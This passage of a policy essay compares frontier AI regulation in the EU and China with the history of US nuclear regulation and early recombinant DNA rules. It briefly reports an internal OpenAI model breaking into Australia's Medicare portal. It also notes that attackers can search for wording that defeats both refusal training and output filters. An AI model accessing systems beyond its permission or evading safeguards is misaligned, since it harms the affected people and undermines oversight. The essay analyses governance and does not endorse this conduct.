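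| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks where the developer can't show that the model adds none, or lacks the expertise to check | Five, including discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | For all identified risks, with exemptions for models similar to existing ones | Four, with discrimination now optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Kept, with exemptions | The same four, plus any others the developer finds through a required process |

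### Who should test the model

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) called for independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. The chairs were unsure how far to go and asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Developers replied that there were too few qualified evaluators and that compulsory outside testing could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) limited it to the cases in the table. It also clarified that a developer could disagree with an evaluator's recommendations and release the model anyway. A developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator after trying in good faith could rely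 on its own tests and explain why.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) broadened the duty again, so that outside evaluators would have to examine every systemic risk the developer had identified. The chairs gave developers until November 2025 to prepare, because participants still doubted that there were enough evaluators. Developers could turn down an evaluator who wouldn't protect their trade secrets. A developer that found nobody suitable could still release its model, but it had to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

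The main exemption was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" one already on the market. To qualify, the new model needed equal or lower scores on the relevant benchmarks or other assessments, among other things. Read literally, this was very strict. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the old one, and chance alone makes each score equally likely to come out higher or lower. The probability that none of ten independent scores comes out higher is

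0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

With three benchmarks it would be 12.5%, so a developer would have had a reason to choose as few as it could justify. The final Code accounts for chance by allowing a small margin of error. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and officials would need access to the tests to dispute it.

A less obvious weakness of the third draft's exemption was that it let developers compare a model with an older one that no outsider had tested. The older model only needed to have gone through the developer's own risk process or to have been on the market before May 2025.

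The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluation and the exemption for similarly safe models. The changes seem to have made the requirement workable without abandoning its purpose, because developers can't hire evaluators who don't exist, and the most capable new models are the least likely to qualify for the exemption. Developers had an interest in claiming that evaluators were scarce, but the claim was plausible.

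### Which risks count

The first list of risks that developers had to consider covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs soon merged automated research into loss of control. Then, in March 2025, they moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

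They said they wanted to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. They considered the omitted risks serious but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. In their notes, they don't attribute this change to any particular group.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this reading of the Act was too narrow. CDT, which campaigns for civil rights online, pointed out that the Act's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) mention harmful bias, discrimination and privacy as examples of systemic risk. The chairs could reply that Article 3 defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and that a fairly simple program can discriminate against job applicants. The text supports both readings, partly because the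 legislators never settled how the examples fit the definition.

The final Code partly meets CDT's objection. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to list possible systemic risks from several broad types, analyse them, and decide which ones their model poses. These types include risks to fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk of this kind, whereas the four named risks are always compulsory.

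Shortening the list removed very little that matters for catastrophic risk. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stayed on it throughout, and the chairs expanded the descriptions of all three. The final list is weaker than the first for the Act's broader aim of protecting fundamental rights.

### Too weak, or beyond the law?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft of the Code, released in March, was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". A change to the publication rules gave some support to this view. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where necessary, while the third required publication only where it was needed to assess or reduce risk.

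The first draft also required developers to send the AI Office their report on a model before deciding to release it. In later drafts, the report was due by the time of release. This made the process less likely to work as an unofficial licensing system, but it meant officials might not start reading about a dangerous model until the day the public could use it.

In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, complained that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations. It also thought some of the listed risks lacked an established scientific consensus. This combination of objections doesn't fit the usual division between industry and its critics.

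Meta refused to sign the final Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, made the opposite complaint to CAIDP's, arguing that the Code contained measures that went far beyond the Act. By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

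Outside evaluation is probably the best example for Meta's side. Article 55 doesn't mention it, and a recital refers to internal or independent external testing only "as appropriate". A company could reasonably argue that a code meant to explain a duty shouldn't make an optional step mandatory. Supporters of the code can answer that signing is voluntary, and that Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. But companies are under some pressure to sign. The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and a company that develops its own method of complying has to persuade officials that the method is adequate.

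Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expected both complaints and placed himself in between. The case that the Code improves on the statute is fairly strong. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the Code had turned the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that would probably make companies safer. Unlike the Act, the Code by Samwald and colleagues specifies when a company should assess its model, what to include and what to send to the AI Office.

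The EU rules still let each developer make the most important decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. The developer defines its own risk levels, but it must justify its choice and estimate when its models will reach the next level. California's approach is similar, but the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption. Developers must adopt the framework at least two weeks before release, so the office should have it about a week beforehand. Officials who think a threshold is too high can at least read the full reasoning and ask about it.

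The Code covers a model's development as well as its release. Developers must run lighter tests at chosen points during training and keep assessing the risks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. In principle, these rules cover the stage at which OpenAI's internal model broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But the Act is about models for the EU market, and the Code's third draft didn't require developers to notify the AI Office about models they would never offer there.

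### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish violations for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is

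0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

A single violation of California's SB 53 costs at most $1 million.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after it received these powers. The requests covered outside evaluations, so companies now had to answer questions about the provision that the chairs had rewritten three times. The scientific panel's later questions for OpenAI and Anthropic were about loss of control, which is on the Code's compulsory list. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

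Anthropic's Mythos shows why a legal power may not be enough. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of partners in April 2026. On 1 June, two months before the enforcement powers began, the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access. According to PPC Land (2026), Anthropic had told EU officials that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The terms of the agreement were unclear at the time.

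The Commission had obtained access to a specialised OpenAI cybersecurity model in May, apparently with less difficulty. Eleven days after the Commission announced the Mythos agreement, the US export order cut off foreign access to Mythos for the rest of June. There is no public account of how the order affected the Commission's access.

The new powers strengthen the Commission's position, because it can now threaten to fine a company or exclude its model from the EU market. But it can't force the US government to let an American company hand over a model. If Washington refused, the Commission might have to choose between accepting a model it hadn't tested and keeping it from European companies, including those that wanted to use it to fix their own software.

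The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU law that amended the AI Act, didn't postpone any of this. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes software for hiring people or assessing their creditworthiness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended.

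### How China writes its AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led most of the country's AI regulation. It is mainly an internet regulator, with long experience controlling online content but much less experience building AI. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how the CAC fills this gap.

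Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel. It starts with a real problem, such as delivery apps that push drivers to take risks, or fake videos. The Communist Party's ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities influence how officials see the problem. Scholars, think tanks, companies and journalists then debate possible solutions, and party and government bodies turn some of these into rules. This account contradicts the common idea that Chinese AI policy simply comes down from the top.

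Specialists still influence a rule after the CAC issues it. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical details with people from state laboratories, universities and companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also gives advice. Companies such as Alibaba and Baidu can explain what is feasible, but they have as much of a stake in the answer as American developers do.

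### From the April draft to the July measures

The CAC published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It issued the final measures in July with six other agencies, including the economic planning commission and the science and industry ministries. The changes were large for three months of work:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
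|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | The company must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | The company must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Banned content | The company must retrain the model within three months so that it can't recur | The company must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month limit |
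| Security assessment | Before any service for the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the company offers no service to the public in China |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amounts; other laws apply |

Some of the April requirements were impossible to meet. A language model predicts likely text, so no developer can guarantee that everything it produces is true. Developers also could not check all the training data by hand, because a person reading 300 words a minute without a break would need about 63,000 years to read ten trillion words.

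Chinese scholars and companies publicly criticised the draft, and Sheehan links the softer final text to that debate and to officials' worries about the economy and falling behind the United States. The other agencies may also have pushed for changes, since several are responsible for economic growth or technology. These influences are hard to separate because the CAC published no equivalent of the European chairs' notes.

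The CAC kept the controls on information that mattered most to it almost intact. Both versions required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that threatened the state. The CAC did weaken the accuracy requirement, so that services had to try to be accurate rather than guarantee it. These changes look much more like making the rules workable than abandoning them, though the exemption for research and internal use also excluded models that could be dangerous before release.

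TC260 then set measurable tests for companies in a technical document of February 2024. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also test the model on at least 300 questions drawn from a set that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Companies use these tests when they apply to register a service with the authorities. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

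An official can understand such results without much knowledge of AI. The government decides which political statements are unacceptable, so it can recognize and count failures. The same method works poorly for catastrophic risk, because refusals don't show what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese standards

TC260's 2024 document advised companies to watch for long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or is used to make biological or chemical weapons. But the 31 risks it listed were mostly about political content, discrimination, business practices and individual rights, and the document set no test for the long-term dangers.

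Chinese frameworks published in 2025 paid more attention to catastrophic risks. In July the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, with "red lines" that developers should not cross. In September TC260 and other bodies, under the CAC's guidance, released version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is not legally binding. It covers loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

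The most detailed recent document is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report published in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors come from the same circles that the CAC consults, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped draft a scholars' proposal for a Chinese AI law, and several foreign experts also took part. The report doesn't represent any government's position.

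Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat catastrophic risk as serious but less urgent than crime, false information and failures of critical systems, which are already causing harm. They argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they still recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and making sure people can take over or shut the system down. Many of these measures resemble those in the EU's Code.

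They define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no compute threshold. Such a definition won't go out of date as quickly as the EU's threshold, but it would be difficult to use in a law because officials would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it.

The report also assesses how prepared 24 countries are. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical testing and at checking whether companies complied.

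China's next step would be to make some of this compulsory. As of December 2026, there was no clear public sign that China required developers to test a model for weapons knowledge or loss of control before release. The CAC could add such a requirement to its existing registration system, and TC260 could write the tests. Writing them would be much harder than deciding which answers a chatbot should refuse, because no government has a reliable test for how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

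## How nuclear safety regulators acquired their expertise

Nuclear regulators also started out without a reliable test for the danger they had to control. When Congress passed the first laws on nuclear power, few of its members understood reactors, and nobody yet knew how a large reactor would fail. But the US government had developed much of the technology and employed many of the people who understood it. No government is in that position with frontier AI.

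### From monopoly to regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a new body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Private companies couldn't use the technology commercially, so the AEC had no industry to regulate. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call this "a virtual Government monopoly". They wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, but their account is often unflattering to the AEC.

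In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Its regulators could draw on the agency's experience with its own test reactors, but they worked for an organisation that badly wanted the new industry to succeed. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby called "unnecessary regulation" the great hazard facing nuclear power.

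The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged each application separately. It couldn't write universal standards because companies were proposing different designs and scientists didn't know, for example, how well steel would last inside a reactor. A company could get a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and settle the remaining questions before it applied for an operating licence. The AEC also relied on outside experts. It took its radiation limits from an unofficial committee of scientists, and asked a panel of part-time specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review each proposal.

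In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an unusually advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's advisory committee warned that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved the permit three to one and refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report.

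Members of Congress couldn't judge whether the reactor was safe, but they could see that the AEC had failed to tell them about the warning. In 1957 they established the advisory committee in law, required its reports on licence applications to be public, and made public hearings compulsory. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor accident. The bill's sponsor chose that figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

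Congress also considered moving regulation to a separate agency. Congressional staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. They were probably right about recruitment, but the AEC kept its conflict of interest for another 17 years.

### When reactors outgrew their regulators

The AEC lost much of its head start in the late 1960s. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so the number of cases per employee rose by a factor of

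7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7

Many of the new plants had a planned capacity of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operating experience came from plants of around 200 megawatts or less.

Larger reactors also posed a different danger. In a small reactor, experts trusted the containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force, set up after a warning from the advisory committee, found that a large reactor's containment might fail in a meltdown. Safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that such systems worked. When its researchers tried one on a model core in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had caused the leak. The result was worrying but far from conclusive, because the model was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core,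 and differed from a power reactor in other ways too.

The AEC handled the test results badly. It had already diverted money from safety research to a type of reactor it was keen to develop, and it now tried to keep the results quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress. It later held public hearings on emergency cooling, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings led to small but important changes in the rules and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed.

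In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving nuclear development to a new energy agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Safety was one motive, but President Nixon, who was dealing with an oil embargo, also wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. By then the government had employed reactor regulators for two decades, so the old objection about recruitment was probably much weaker.

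### How safety became measurable

The AEC usually imagined a severe accident and required equipment that could handle it. This showed whether a plant should survive that accident, but not how likely a disaster was. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to estimate that likelihood by breaking an accident into steps. An event tree, one of its main tools, starts with something going wrong and traces what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

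Suppose a reactor's cooling system leaks once every 100 years on average, a frequency of 0.01 per year. The reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core. Each pump fails 1% of the time when operators need it. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building then has a 10% chance of failing.

| What happens after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
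| First pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| First pump fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Both pumps fail, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0000009 |
| Both pumps fail, containment fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

The rates in the last two rows add up to one melted core per million years. That is too rare for engineers to observe, but they can measure how often pumps fail.

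The multiplication only works if the two pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that their power cables run through the same tray, and that in one leak in 1,000 something damages the tray and disables both. The chance that both pumps fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times the earlier figure of 0.0001, so the core would now melt about once every 90,000 years. Adding a third pump barely helps if its cable runs through the same tray. With three independent pumps, the core would melt once every 100 million years, but with the shared tray it would still melt about once every 100,000 years.

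A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrated the problem in March 1975. A technician using a lit candle to look for air leaks ignited the insulation around the control cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment, including the backups, at one of the two affected reactors.

In 1972 the AEC had commissioned a full assessment of reactor risk from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The resulting Reactor Safety Study was published in October 1975, and the NRC describes it as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The study estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years, and concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or plane crashes.

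Critics doubted that the team had found every route to a serious accident. The NRC asked outside scientists led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and they reported in 1978. They wanted the NRC to use the study's method more widely. But they thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and they couldn't tell whether its estimate of the risk was too high or too low. They also said the executive summary, the part most people would read, described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

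The review also warned that the NRC's rules and research still concentrated on breaks in large pipes, even though the study had traced much of the risk to small leaks, minor malfunctions and human error.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments didn't show this clearly, and the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing coolant. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it back to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

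The containment building at Three Mile Island held. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, of which fewer than 20 curies escaped, and later studies found no increase in cancer nearby that researchers could attribute to the accident. The accident did much more harm to the reputation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) than to public health. The NRC's chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days before his staff established that the bubble contained too little oxygen to do so.

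The accident says surprisingly little about whether Rasmussen's estimate was right. If American plants had run for a combined 500 years by then, which is roughly correct, the estimate implied that the chance of at least one melted core was

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

One accident couldn't settle the question, because unlikely things happen. The accident was much better evidence that the study and the Lewis group had been right about the danger of small failures and human error.

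President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the most serious problems were with people and organisations, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), more than with equipment. The NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and writing detailed rules, and had come to equate compliance with safety. Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

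The NRC also tightened the training and testing of operators, encouraged the use of simulators and paid more attention to small failures. According to Walker and Wellock, similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the information and passed it on. The NRC set up a new office to do this.

The NRC also expanded its programme of resident inspectors, putting at least two at every plant site. Resident inspectors work at the plant, so they can watch the operators, check equipment and read records without waiting for the company to report something. They may start to see things as the company does, so the NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after several years. A government official stationed at OpenAI might have heard about the Medicare portal breach weeks before Services Australia did.

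### Companies that inspect each other

The nuclear industry had its own reasons to change. The thesis *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes a series of organisations that the industry created to coordinate its own reforms. The best known is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies that ran nuclear plants founded in late 1979.

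INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work and compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the results into account.

*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why this worked. After Three Mile Island, every company knew that a serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so executives were willing to pressure the managers of badly run plants in other states. The inspectors were also hard to fool, because they did the same work at their own plants.

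But Rees thought peer pressure worked only if there was also a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained to the board of the plant's owner, and the top executives left. The threat of NRC action gave companies a reason to listen to their peers.

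AI developers share a similar risk, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them. They also have engineers who could judge each other's work. However, they compete for the same customers and their methods are often their most valuable secrets, whereas American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies and lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI, as no federal agency has a standing power to shut down an unsafe model.

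### Did the rules make reactors too expensive?

Critics blame the NRC for much of the decline in American reactor building. Utilities ordered no new plants for decades after 1978. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports President Trump's comparison, in which the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. The second figure must leave out projects authorised earlier, because the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors to operate at full power in the 1980s.

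AIER (2026), a free-market institute, argues that "activist regulation" contributed to delays and cost overruns. It also blames government subsidies, which encouraged companies to try many designs and to build much larger plants very quickly. The record of the 1960s supports the second explanation, because General Electric and Westinghouse misjudged what reactors would cost and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on plants sold at a fixed price, before the stricter rules of the 1970s.

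Rules are probably most expensive when they change during construction. Suppose a company has spent $3 billion on an unfinished plant with money borrowed at 8% a year, and a new safety requirement delays it by two years. The extra interest alone is

$3 billion × (1.08² − 1) ≈ $0.5 billion

The AEC's permits made this more likely because they let companies start building before anyone had answered the main safety questions. Some of the cost that people attribute to strict regulation may therefore have come from approving large designs too early.

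Critics also rightly point out that utilities that gave up on reactors in the 1970s often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people too. A regulator that considers only accidents can therefore make the public less safe overall. The rules' share of the total cost is hard to estimate, because plants grew larger, interest rates rose and the rules became stricter at about the same time.

### The overhaul since 2025

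President Trump accepted the critics' case. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14300, which gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a licence for a new reactor and requires it to consider economic and national security benefits as well as safety. The order also called for a complete revision of the agency's regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the final versions were due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The agency didn't finish in time. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying some final rules would come "deeper into next calendar year".

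| Change | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| A licensing route for any type of reactor (Part 53) | Final since March 2026 |
| Reuse of data from Energy and Defense Department reactors | Final since October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when someone contests a licence | Applies to new cases from 3 December 2026 |
| Narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
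| Broad rewrite of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Changes to radiation protection | Proposed by September 2026 |

Some of these changes fix real problems. The NRC had written its older rules for reactors cooled with ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. The agency also still responds to comments. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers could represent people at hearings.

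The change to the advisory committee is harder to defend. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. It will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee objected to the Detroit reactor and was the first to warn about melted cores in large plants. It could still give such a warning about a new design, but it will have less chance to notice problems that the agency hasn't asked about.

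The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. Its workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the overhaul. About 740 people left, mostly through retirement or resignation, and 270 joined. The main conclusion of the GAO's report, *Nuclear Power: Actions Needed to Improve NRC's Assessment of Its Workforce Needs* (September 2026), is that the NRC should better assess what staff it needs.

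The loss of experienced staff may matter more than the number who left. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more posts. NRC officials told the GAO that more efficient methods could eliminate the need for about 300 posts, and the agency has shown it can work faster, recently approving construction of a small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. It will take years of operation to find out whether the reviews are as good, and the GAO said it was too soon to assess whether efficiency has made up for the lost staff. The NRC is still far larger than Britain's AISI.

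The White House has also gained more influence over the agency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He may be right about individual licences, but Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, so the others know that they could lose their jobs too. The order also asks the NRC to consider economic benefits, which brings back a little of the AEC's old conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

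Trump's orders aren't the only cause of this shift. In January 2025, months before he signed them, the NRC changed its mission statement to recognise its role in "enabling nuclear technology". *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) finds that the current reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warns that further changes could damage public confidence unless the government targets them carefully.

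### How AI differs

| | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the knowledge first? | The government and its laboratories | Private developers |
| Can inspectors count the hazard? | Mostly, because fuel and equipment are physical | They can count chips but not capabilities |
| Do regulators know the failure rates? | For many parts, after decades of operation | Rarely |
| How fast do designs change? | Over years or decades | Over months |

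The nuclear regulators' first advantage came from the government's monopoly, and AI institutes can't copy it. AISI and CAISI have had to recruit people from the companies whose models they test. The AEC's experience also suggests that a head start can disappear quickly. The reactors of the late 1960s were the closest nuclear equivalent of today's AI models, because companies were building each generation much larger than the last. The AEC planned a test reactor in the early 1960s to study loss of coolant, but it still wasn't ready in 1970. A test of an AI model that took even one year could easily finish after the developer had replaced the model.

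Event trees are also harder to use for AI. Suppose a developer protects a model with training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its answers and a team that looks for suspicious accounts. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, a dangerous request gets through once in a million attempts. At that rate, someone who made 100,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of success. The real chance could be much higher, because an attacker can look for wording that defeats both the training and the filter. Past failure rates are a much better guide for pumps, which fail without anyone trying to make them fail.

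A developer who doesn't trust the final number from an event tree could still use the tree to find weak points, by asking at each step whether a single mistake or trick would disable several safeguards. The Lewis group valued Rasmussen's method for much the same reason, though it doubted his estimate.

### Counting centrifuges and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), unlike the NRC, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and detect traces of material that shouldn't be there, without being as skilled as the engineers who built the plant. Rost argues that AI capabilities "have no equivalent" to this physical evidence, which is an important flaw in the common suggestion to use the IAEA as a model for international control of AI. A test can show that a model is able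 to do something dangerous but can't prove that it is unable to.

Supporters of controls on computing hardware reply that inspectors can count chips and data centres. A few companies make most of the advanced chips, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors can also use a chip count to limit how large a training run could have been. Suppose an inspector found 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can do at most about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer claimed to have used no other hardware, she could rule out a larger training run in that period without understanding the model.

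This is a good reply for computing power. A centrifuge isn't a bomb either, and inspectors who count centrifuges learn only how quickly a country could enrich uranium. But physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, and that amount doesn't fall. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous capability needs, and better algorithms keep reducing it. Model weights are also harder to track than enriched uranium, because a thief can copy them and run them on a few chips that no inspector would notice.

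Counting chips would therefore be most useful for finding large training runs that a company or country hadn't declared. Someone would still have to test the finished model, with all the problems that Rost describes. A good count also doesn't guarantee a quick response. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. The agency had also missed a secret programme in Iraq and had to improve its methods.

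## How biological research came to be regulated

Biological research is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment, where inspectors can count centrifuges. A dangerous microbe can be grown from a sample too small to see, in a laboratory that looks much like any other. The scientists who did the research proposed the first rules for genetic engineering, before anyone was known to have been hurt and before most politicians had heard of the technique.

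### The scientists' own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire a dangerous trait and escape. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off the experiments that seemed riskiest. This moratorium had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it.

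The panel also asked for an international conference, which was held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), 150 scientists attended and recommended matching the precautions for each experiment to its "perceived hypothetical risk". Physical containment would keep organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as filters and sealed cabinets, while biological containment would use organisms too weak to survive outside it.

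The scientists at Asilomar had a conflict of interest, since they were proposing rules for their own work. The organisers also left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. This probably helped the scientists agree within a few days, but it meant the first rules dealt with accidents and barely covered misuse.

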